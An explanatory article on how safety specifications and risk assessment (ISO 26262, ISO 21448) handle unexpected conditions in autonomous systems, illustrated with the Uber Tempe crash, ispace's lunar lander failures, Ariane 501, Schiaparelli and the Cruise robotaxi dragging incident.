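# Safety specifications for autonomous systems under unexpected conditions, and how risk assessment informs them

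## What a safety specification is and how risk assessment shapes it

A safety specification states, in words or mathematics, what a system must always or never do to avoid harming anyone. Ordinary machines have them too, but they matter more for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones, delivery robots and spacecraft, because these often operate with nobody at the controls to correct them when something unexpected happens. Engineers write the specification early, build and test against it, and later cite it in the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

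Every specification rests on assumptions about the conditions the system will meet, and some of those assumptions will fail. An unexpected condition is one that the designers did not foresee, or that they judged too rare or too mild to design for. That judgement comes from risk assessment, in which engineers look for hazards (system states that can lead to harm), estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide which risks need a requirement.

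### A robot that must stop before touching a person

Suppose a small robot carries parcels along the corridors of an office building, and its makers want it to stop before touching a person. Stated that baldly, the rule is impossible to keep, since someone can step out of a doorway ten centimetres in front of the wheels. The makers have to say what they are counting on. Let the sensors detect any person within a distance *d*. Let the robot drive at speed *v*, react after a delay *t* and brake with a deceleration of at least *a*, and let nobody walk towards it faster than *w*. Between detection and standstill the robot covers *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, and the person covers *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) in the same time. The robot therefore stands still before contact as long as

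*vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) < *d*.

In an invented but ordinary case, the robot and the person both move at 1.5 metres per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the brakes slow the robot at 1.5 metres per second squared. The left-hand side is then 0.30 + 0.75 + 1.80 = 2.85 metres, so sensors with a range of 3 metres are just good enough. If A is the whole list of assumptions and G is the guarantee that the robot is at rest before any contact, the specification is A ⇒ G, which means that if the assumptions hold, the guarantee holds.

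If a cleaner mops the corridor, the available deceleration halves, and the robot needs 5.1 metres to stop but still has only 3. It detects a person, brakes as its makers intended and hits her at about 0.8 metres per second. It has not violated its specification, because an implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The wet floor makes A false, so A ⇒ G is true whatever the robot does, even if it accelerates. A mathematical proof that the software satisfies A ⇒ G would still be valid after the collision, but it would not have protected the person.

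One option for the makers is to design for wet floors from the start, which means a slower robot every day of the year. Another is to keep the robot off wet floors by writing dryness into its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, time and traffic in which a system is designed to work. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, collected six published definitions of the term, which do not agree. One covers the conditions for which a driving system is designed, another everything it can be exposed to on the road, and a third only the domain over which it can operate safely. Under the first, which is the usual definition and comes from the engineering body SAE, a system can be inside its ODD and still be unsafe. The ODD also leaves out many assumptions. Before switching the robot on, a building manager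 can check that the floors are dry, that it is within working hours and that there are no stairs, but not that no one will come round a corner at a run.

A further option is to let the robot find out for itself. At 0.5 metres per second it needs less than 1.6 metres on the wet floor, so a robot that detected the loss of grip could slow down and regain its guarantee. That takes a monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the assumptions or the specification still hold, and a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue its task as specified. (Run-time assurance, where a simple verified controller takes over from the main one, is an elaborate version of the same pairing.)

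Osborne and Hawkins, of the University of York, did this for real office delivery robots. In the laboratory they tested sensors against a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container, under different light levels, angles and colour temperatures. No single sensor detected all of them in all lighting. Their analysis then showed that the robot is effectively blind if its infrared camera fails when the lighting has also failed and the light level is at or below 11 lux. The light level, the health of the camera and the state of the lamps therefore all need monitors, and a further check has to confirm that the robot slowed down when told to. The light threshold also needs a margin on either side, or passing clouds would switch the robot between normal and restricted operation every few seconds. Their advice on what to monitor also applies well to the mopped corridor, where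 the variable to monitor is loss of friction, because the assumption is about friction and rain or spillage is only one cause of its loss.

A fallback normally aims at a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the system can stay without much danger. For road vehicles, *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues, 2024) describes the manoeuvre that leads there as one that brings the vehicle to a stable, stopped state. Stopping has its own assumptions, above all that the place where the vehicle stops is harmless, so a fallback is a second A ⇒ G with a different A. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes two incidents in San Francisco in 2022, in which nobody was hurt. In June, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped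 in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. In September, one stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. The workshop's participants concluded that a plain stop is not always the safest way to fail, and that developers have to work out what failing safely means for each system and situation.

### How ISO 26262 rates a risk

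No team can design, test and monitor for everything, so it needs a way of ranking. Carmakers use ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which first appeared in 2011. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, sets out its procedure for hazard analysis and risk assessment. The analysts list the ways in which a function could malfunction. They then place each malfunction in different driving situations, and wherever the pairing could hurt someone they record a hazardous event. Each hazardous event receives three ratings:

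- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the driving situation concerned, runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It refers to what the driver can do, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out, and not to what the vehicle's electronics can do.

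The ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (weakest) to D (strictest). In Schildbach's statement of the rule, analysts add the three ratings, unless any is zero, in which case there is no level. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives only "quality management" (QM), meaning normal engineering practice with no special safety measures. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gets a D, three get a C, six get a B, eight get an A, and the remaining 18 get only QM.

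For automated vehicles the scheme loses one of its dimensions. A passenger who may be blind, or may never have learned to drive, cannot rescue the situation, so Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 almost across the board. The level then depends on severity and exposure alone:

| With C3 | E1 (very low) | E2 (low) | E3 (medium) | E4 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM | QM | A | B |
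| S2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

If a driverless van's brakes fail to respond with a pedestrian ahead on a city street, an analyst would probably rate the hazard S3, E4, C3, which sums to 10 and gives level D. If the same failure happens in a situation the van will hardly ever meet, such as a person lying in the road of a closed tunnel, the rating becomes S3, E1, C3, which sums to 7 and gives level A. The method therefore sets weaker requirements for rare conditions even when the harm is just as severe. If the analyst also thinks that somebody could usually intervene (C2), the sum for the rare case falls to 6 and it gets no level.

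For random hardware faults, Schildbach gives a target of 10 failures per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 at ASIL C and B, and lists no target for A. Every requirement derived from a hazardous event inherits that event's ASIL, down to individual chips and pieces of software, so one low exposure rating at the start can make many later requirements less strict.

This scheme is hard to fault in principle as a way to divide a limited budget among known dangers. Risk combines likelihood and severity, and if a situation is a hundred times rarer, a failure rate a hundred times higher in that situation produces the same number of injuries. Work on the closed tunnel also takes effort away from the crossing outside a school.

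However, it has weaknesses in practice, all of which concern exposure. Analysts rate each rare situation separately, even though a hundred rare situations, each one hundredth as frequent as an ordinary one, add up to the same driving time as the ordinary one. The standard tells analysts not to divide situations so finely that the level drops, which guards against manipulating the ratings but doesn't provide a way to rate the total.

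The estimates are also uncertain. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on this kind of assessment, compared them with a simple rule-based method. The rules put every urban-road and highway scenario at E4 and every parking scenario at E3 before any reduction. On the integrity level, the rules achieved a macro-averaged F1 of 0.171 and the best model configuration achieved 0.261. This measure weighs all classes equally, and a score of 1 means full agreement with the reference answers. These low scores suggest that a simple description of the scenario leaves out much of the reasoning behind a rating, though they don't prove that human experts would disagree with one another to the same extent.

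The standard's definition of exposure also limits what the assessment covers. *SAFARI* paraphrases it as the probability of encountering a situation "under normal or reasonably foreseeable vehicle use". A situation that nobody foresaw has no row in the table, so it gets no rating, not even a low one, and leads to no requirement.

Engineers who build emergency functions encounter these limits early. Arab and colleagues assessed a system that swerves like a stunt driver when braking alone cannot prevent a crash, for example when a scooter rider suddenly blocks the path. They found the classic analysis too coarse for such edge cases, so they added a separate evaluation of the severity of possible losses to distinguish a damaged car from a dead rider. They also redefined controllability as what the manoeuvring system can do, since the driver was no longer involved. They concede that nobody knows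 all the situations in which the function will be needed.

### Hazards in which nothing has broken

ISO 26262 has a second limit that, for autonomous systems, matters at least as much as its treatment of rare events. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning departures from the design intent, so it misses hazards that arise when the design intent is itself inadequate. For example, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may work as designed and still miss a transparent container. Schildbach observed that this gap was trivial or minor for airbags and stability control, whose tasks are narrow, but a major challenge for automated vehicles.

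A second standard, ISO 21448, fills the gap. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, and it appeared in full in 2022 after a preliminary version. Its central notion is the triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave hazardously although no part of it has broken. Low sun in a camera is one, and so is the wet corridor floor. The standard sorts the scenarios a system may meet by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas:

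| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the system copes, and the developers have evidence of it | Area 2: developers redesign the system or restrict its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: the system would cope, though nobody has checked | Area 3: developers search, by test driving, simulation and analysis |

Developers work to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. They shrink the known area by redesigning the system and restricting its use. The unknown area shrinks only when someone finds a hazardous scenario, by chance or by searching, which then counts as known and can be treated. Developers cannot count the scenarios they have not found, so at best they can infer something about the size of the unknown area from how often testing still reveals scenarios they did not expect.

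For deciding how much risk is too much, ISO 21448 leans on its predecessor. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a comparison of how safety standards represent risk, found that its section on risk evaluation mostly refers back to ISO 26262. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which proposes a model for analysing such hazards in AI-based driving systems, describes the usual practice: developers reuse the classes for severity, exposure and controllability, then set acceptance criteria, for instance an upper limit on the crash rate for each class of severity. The arithmetic behind such a limit is a product:

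P(hazardous scenario) = P(condition) × P(hazardous behaviour | condition).

Suppose the makers of the delivery robot accept one hazardous scenario per million hours. If a condition occurs once in a thousand hours, the robot can mishandle it one time in a thousand and still meet the criterion. If the condition occurs once in a million hours, the robot can mishandle it every time. So although ISO 21448 covers a large class of hazards that its predecessor did not, it still allows a higher failure rate in rarer conditions, much as its predecessor did.

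### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains an unusually full record of a triggering condition and its effects.

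The vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber limited testing in the area to mapped routes at up to 45 miles per hour, excluded highways, heavy rain and heavy snow, and allowed driving by day and night. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Its design, however, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB. The software predicted an object's path from its track so far and a likely goal based on its class. A vehicle in a lane would probably follow the lane, but the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It might still predict such a crossing from the person's observed movement, but only if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously, because it discarded an object's earlier track whenever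 the class changed. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again and then a bicycle, switching back and forth several times, but never as a pedestrian. After each switch, it treated her as a new object that seemed to be standing still.

The software did not place her in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. This triggered a one-second pause that Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed before any emergency braking. During the pause, the system would check the danger or the operator would take over. If braking at the permitted maximum could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the vehicle would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The operator had been looking down at her phone, and she turned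 the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour.

Because of this assumption, the software recognised the emergency too late for the vehicle to stop within the system's own braking limits. The vehicle was travelling at 44 miles per hour when it first detected the woman, about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Stopping from that speed within those limits (7 metres per second squared, built up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed) takes roughly 41 metres. By the time the software recognised an emergency, a little over 20 metres remained. Uber later replayed the sensor data through revised software, which kept an object's track when its class changed and allowed for crossings anywhere. The company reported that this version would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That is a manufacturer's simulation of its own product, but the distances also suggest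 that the vehicle could have stopped in time if it had braked earlier.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the contributing factors. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training prepared them for it. An analyst following ISO 26262 alone could have missed the hazard because no part failed, but checking the design documents would have shown how the system would respond to a person crossing outside a crosswalk.

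### Three ways for a condition to be unexpected

Tempe also shows that "unexpected" covers several different failures, which call for different remedies.

Analysts fail to imagine some conditions, which therefore have no rating, requirement or dedicated test. These conditions fall in the unknown hazardous area of ISO 21448, and reconsidering old ratings will not find them. The only remedies are to search more widely or to build a system that behaves tolerably in conditions nobody described.

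Other conditions appear in the analysis, but the analysts judged them negligible or left them to somebody else. The remedy is to count how often these conditions occur in operation, which shows whether the very low exposure rating was right, and to check whether the other safeguard exists. Uber's handling of people who cross mid-block looks like an example. The company knew of them and trained its operators for them, but left them out of the software's goals and relied on an attentive human as the safeguard. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the automation gets better.

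A third group consists of conditions that the designers foresaw and provided for but the system did not recognise. A requirement to brake for pedestrians has no effect while the software classifies a pedestrian as a stationary unknown object. More scenario analysis would add little here. The system needs better perception, or a monitor that detects when perception has become unreliable. The Tempe crash also belongs in this group, because Uber's system had a class for pedestrians but never applied it to the victim. Accidents often involve more than one of these failures.

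### Whether engineers can specify for the unforeseen

There is open disagreement about what engineers should try to do about conditions that nobody imagined. For Osborne and Hawkins, surprises have to be dealt with during development. People trust the operator of a traditional system to react sensibly to surprises, but with an autonomous system they often cannot, so the developers must be more confident that "all possible hazardous scenarios are understood prior to operation".

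*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that trying to anticipate every situation in advance is hopeless as a complete strategy. People will invent new objects after the system has gone into service. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money, and count on nearby humans to cope. Successful products end up in places their makers never studied. The combinations of actors and variables grow exponentially, so no test can cover them all, and attackers deliberately look for whatever the developers overlooked. But Marron and colleagues think engineers can still prepare for surprises. Drivers in Japan in 2011 met a tsunami wave on the road, made U-turns and drove away, presumably without ever having practised it. Engineers can build in similarly general rules, such as getting away from danger, finding shelter when under attack, and slowing down when the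 system cannot understand what is happening. They can also equip a system to probe an unfamiliar object (a robot can nudge a box to see whether it is empty), to notice that it is repeating a failed action, to copy what other road users are doing, and to ask for help.

The two positions are closer than their opening claims suggest. Osborne and Hawkins admit that a complete definition of the operating context could be intractable in an open environment. They warn against trying to catalogue every possible object, and propose a spiral process in which analysts start with a rough model and add detail only where a safety analysis shows the need. They also consider it inevitable that the system will at times leave the conditions it was designed for, so they want monitors and a reduced mode of operation. Marron and colleagues, in turn, want developers to study the environment extensively first.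 The two sides still disagree about whether a system may start work while its developers expect to have missed some hazards. Marron and colleagues assume this will be the case for any system in the open world, whereas Osborne and Hawkins treat the missed hazards as a shortfall to reduce beforehand.

A rule like "slow down when you cannot understand what is happening" has the form of a specification, if A then G, but the system still needs a way to decide when A is true, and "not understood" is no easier to detect than "pedestrian". Marron and colleagues leave this to separate definitions, which would sort sensor data into categories such as danger or incomprehension, and those definitions have their own assumptions. The rule also has to be adapted to each setting. Slowing down means a lower speed on a highway but can mean an immediate stop on a factory floor.

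The Tempe crash gives the rule some support. If the software reclassifies an object repeatedly within four seconds, that is a fair sign that it cannot identify the object. A vehicle that slowed at that sign would have had time to stop, even if no designer had thought of jaywalkers. It would also have slowed for many harmless changes in classification, and Uber said it had suppressed emergency braking because of false alarms of that sort. Neither paper measures how many needless slowdowns such a rule would cause. Marron and colleagues drew their list from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students, and Osborne and Hawkins had applied their method to only one kind of robot.

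## The lunar lander that rejected a correct altitude reading

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, an uncrewed lander crashed at Atlas crater on the Moon because its software had discarded correct altitude readings. The Tokyo company ispace built the lander for Hakuto-R Mission 1, the company's first landing attempt, and published an analysis of the flight data a month later (ispace, 2023). The rule that failed protected a spacecraft rather than a person, but it has the same form as a safety specification, and it failed because it relied on an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

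### Five kilometres too high

The lander's computer estimated the craft's altitude by adding up accelerations from an inertial measurement unit to track how far it had descended. Errors in this estimate grow with time, so the software corrected it using a laser rangefinder, which measured the distance to the ground. According to slides from ispace's briefing, the first correction came at 16:35 UTC, about 15 km up, after which the estimate and the rangefinder readings began to converge.

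Around 16:38 the lander crossed the rim of the crater. The ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. The software classed the jump as a sensor malfunction and stopped using the rangefinder, and the descent continued on the inertial estimate alone. At 16:43 that estimate reached zero. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending at roughly that speed and would have needed more than an hour to reach the ground, but its propellant ran out about a minute later.

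SpaceNews reported that the lander hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second. That fits the rest of the account, since a fall from 5 km in lunar gravity lasts about 80 seconds and ends at about 127 metres per second. Most of the evidence comes from the company, but Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, notes that amateur radio observers who followed the lander's transmissions had independently concluded that the lander ended its descent in free fall.

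### What the rule took for granted

Engineers call this kind of rule a plausibility filter. It specifies that the software should ignore a reading that differs from its estimate by more than a threshold. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company had chosen it deliberately, "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That aim was sensible, because if a broken rangefinder reads 3 km too high and the software accepts it, the lander brakes too late and hits the ground at speed. *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), also treats rejecting unsuitable measurements as a standard part of spacecraft navigation design.

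The rule depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the ground never rises or falls by more than the threshold between one accepted reading and the next. If it does, a working rangefinder fails the test. The second is that the inertial estimate can guide the rest of the landing alone once the software rejects the rangefinder. This is doubtful even over flat ground. An uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.001 m/s² over the five minutes between the rim and the supposed touchdown shifts the estimated altitude by ½ × 0.001 × 300² = 45 metres. The estimate could cover a short rangefinder dropout, but could hardly replace the rangefinder for the rest of the descent.

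An invented example shows how the filter behaves at a cliff. The threshold is 1,000 metres, the lander descends 100 metres between readings, and the software moves its estimate halfway towards any reading it accepts.

| Reading | Estimate before | Rangefinder | Difference | Result | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,040 | 6,000 | −40 | accepted | 6,020 |
| 2 | 5,920 | 5,900 | −20 | accepted | 5,910 |
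| 3 (past the rim) | 5,810 | 8,800 | +2,990 | rejected | 5,810 |
| 4 | 5,710 | 8,700 | +2,990 | rejected | 5,710 |
| 61 | 10 | 3,000 | +2,990 | rejected | 10 |

The filter never recovers because the estimate and the true altitude fall at the same rate, so each rejection preserves the error that causes the next one. On the real flight, the gap even widened, from just over 3 km at the rim to about 5 km at the end.

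Now suppose that there is no cliff, and that from the third reading onwards a fault adds 3,000 metres to everything the rangefinder reports. The readings in the table stay the same, so no threshold can separate the two cases, but this time the filter saves the lander. The only difference is how likely each explanation was beforehand. If such a fault occurs on one landing in a thousand, and the chance of a 3 km cliff under a flight path over a plain is one in a million, then a jump over the plain is a thousand times more likely to come from a fault. On a path that crosses a 3 km rim, the cliff is certain, and the odds are a thousand to one in favour of the cliff.

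### The change of landing site

ispace moved its lander from the first kind of path to the second. When the mission passed its critical design review in February 2021, the target was Lacus Somniorum, a basalt plain with few craters. The company later switched to a site inside Atlas. According to Mehta, it settled on the new target only a month before the launch in December 2022, and its extensive testing had been for the old one. Ujiie said the purpose of the change was "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for ispace and the customers whose payloads it carried.

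ispace had run many landing simulations, but it concluded that they did not adequately include the terrain along the new approach. It also named the late change of site as a major contributing factor. The American company Draper had developed the landing software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace, because the fault lay in the requirements that ispace had set.

On a scale like the one in ISO 26262, exposure to a 3 km step in the ground had gone from almost the lowest class to the highest, while the software stayed the same. The rim was easy to foresee because it is a permanent feature of the crater. A short check would have compared the largest step in the ground under the planned path with the threshold. But somebody had to know that the threshold was relevant to the choice of site. People choosing a site for the sake of its payloads would have no reason to think about a fault-handling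 rule in the navigation software, unless the specification included the condition "valid only where the ground does not step by more than this".

### Ariane 5's maiden flight

The European rocket Ariane 5 had been lost in a similar way 27 years earlier. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

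One part of that software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. It served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Seven variables could overflow in such a conversion, and engineers protected only four of them to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin. The value stayed within the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

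When the value overflowed, the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The units shut down because their specification required it after any software exception, so that a backup could take over. The Board blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures", and ispace's filter was based on the same idea. Both designs treated an unexpected value as evidence of broken equipment and so disabled equipment that was working.

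The partners in the Ariane project had also agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier never tested the unit against it. The Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the failure. It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

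Both cases support the view that a system's makers must repeat the risk assessment when its intended use changes, and that recommendation gives them a practical way to do so. If they have listed their assumptions, they can check which ones the new trajectory or site affects instead of starting from nothing. Changing proven software can introduce new errors, which is a reason to leave it alone, and the Board presumed that the Ariane engineers had reasoned this way. But successful flights are evidence only about similar conditions, and the argument that the code was safe no longer applied when Ariane 5 reused it.

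### Possible repairs and their costs

A second rangefinder would have helped if the software had compared the two. When both read 8,800 metres, a cliff is a far more likely explanation than two identical faults at the same time. A second unit used only as a spare would not have helped, because under ispace's rule the software would have tested its reading against the same wrong estimate and rejected it too. *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019) describes an Indian design with such a spare, a second laser rangefinder carried as a backup. Another sensor also adds mass, power consumption and expense, and Ariane's twin units show that a copy gives little protection against a shared weakness.

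An instrument of a different kind is more independent, and Hakuto-R had one, a radar velocimeter that measures speed relative to the ground. It should have started delivering data below 2 km. When the lander's estimated altitude fell below 2 km, no data came, presumably because its true altitude was more than 4 km. If the software had considered both instruments together, the possible explanations would have been two instrument failures within minutes or one wrong altitude estimate.

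A simpler repair is for the software to keep comparing the rejected readings with one another and accept them again if they stay consistent. In the example, they fall by 100 metres each time, which matches the lander's descent. After five readings, the software could adopt the latest, 8,400 metres, as its new estimate. This adds a short delay but still screens out a sensor that sticks at one value or jumps at random. It does not screen out a constant offset of 3,000 metres, because those readings also fall by 100 metres each time.

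Re-admitting a rejected sensor can also go wrong. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in October 2016 under a rule nearly the opposite of ispace's. According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the craft swung so hard when its parachute opened that it exceeded the inertial unit's range, and the software's estimate of its attitude ended up wrong by about 165 degrees. The software used that estimate to convert the radar's slanting distance into an altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4,000 metres would come out as an altitude of roughly −3,900 metres. The radar and inertial data failed a consistency check for more than five seconds, but the software then used the radar anyway, on the logic that landing was impossible without it. Because the calculated altitude was negative, the software released the parachute and switched the thrusters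 off after three seconds, about 3.7 km up.

Schiaparelli's radar gave no sign of a fault. A disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong, and Schiaparelli's designers had provided no way to treat the attitude estimate as unreliable. They had also not included a check that the computed altitude was physically possible.

The third repair is to give the filter a map. The software would then predict an altitude of about 8,810 metres just past the rim and accept a reading of 8,800. But the prediction depends on where the lander is relative to the rim. If the horizontal position is uncertain by 500 metres either way and the lander crosses the ground at 100 metres per second, there are about 10 seconds during which it may or may not have passed the rim. The filter has to accept a 3 km disagreement during that time, so it would also accept a real fault of that size. Each new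 site also needs a new map and new tests. Raising the threshold to 4,000 metres for the whole descent would be simpler, but it would remove the protection against a 3 km fault throughout.

For a lander with a single rangefinder, the best compromise is probably to re-admit readings after a jump only if the jump persists and the map shows a step of about that size nearby. A fault would then pass only if it produced a lasting jump that matched a mapped step near the lander at that moment.

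Carpenter and D'Souza also recommend that ground controllers be able to override the automatic rejection test by command. ispace's controllers would have had about five minutes to do so, but they would first have had to notice the problem, and the company says the descent matched expectations until the scheduled landing time.

### The second mission

For its second mission, ispace planned to refine the landing software, simulate a wider range of terrain, run more field tests of the velocimeter and settle the landing requirements earlier. Ujiie told Nature that the company had modified the software and "carefully selected how to approach the landing site". Choosing the approach limits the conditions the filter has to handle without changing the filter itself.

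The second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software and attributed the crash to a hardware anomaly in the laser rangefinder, which produced valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. The rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that the first mission's supplier had stopped making its model, so Resilience carried one that had not flown before. Replacing a component calls for a new assessment, as changing the landing site does.

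SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials said the software fixes had worked. The flight tested them only partly, because valid readings arrived late and ispace had chosen the approach carefully. It did show that the concern behind the original filter was reasonable, because this time the rangefinder was at fault. But a filter can only discard bad readings, and Resilience had no other instrument that could supply good ones in time. After the first crash, ispace had expected no significant increase in development costs. After the second, it estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding their tests would add up to 1.5 billion yen, about 10 million dollars, to the cost of its next two missions.

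## The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath, because a fallback was designed to get it out of traffic after a collision. Just as ispace's software had misclassified a cliff as a broken sensor, the taxi's software misclassified a person in front of the car as something that had struck its side. Driving on probably made her injuries much worse.

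The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Most of the public evidence comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for the boards of the two companies, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical annex. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research centre, notes that much of the annex is redacted and that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, which would make their admissions more credible than their excuses.

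### The crash

At 9:29 pm the robotaxi, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light changed, both cars drove straight on towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. A woman was crossing there against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below, from Exponent and Koopman, count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

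| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
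| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

The first impact exposed a design assumption that the software needed to check predicted paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. The software tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But according to Exponent, it "did not consider the potential of a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian". The robotaxi had also kept accelerating while she was in its lane because the software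 predicted that she would be gone in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, from 21.5 feet away. When the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi was moving slightly slower and was still about 75 feet from the point of contact. If it had braked then for the crash in the next lane, it would have had more than three times the distance it needed. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Exponent's case about human drivers is stronger, because they typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed another second to stop.

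### Why the software registered a side impact

After any collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where, and how badly, and used that estimate to choose a response. For the most serious collisions, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For less serious ones, it made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road.

To find the point of impact, the software checked where it had tracked nearby objects just before contact. Its tracking of the woman had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It braked only because it detected something in the road ahead. She was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors it relied on. They could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next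 lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, registered a side impact and chose the outermost lane stop.

Better classification would not have changed the car's decision to pull over, because the collision software already treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, and still allowed the car to drive on after hitting one with its side. That rule was doubtful even when the car correctly identified a side impact, since a person knocked down beside a car can end up against a wheel.

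The second error was in the software's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it met the requirement for where to stop. But the map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software concluded that the car had farther to go. If the software had correctly identified either the impact location or the lane edge, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

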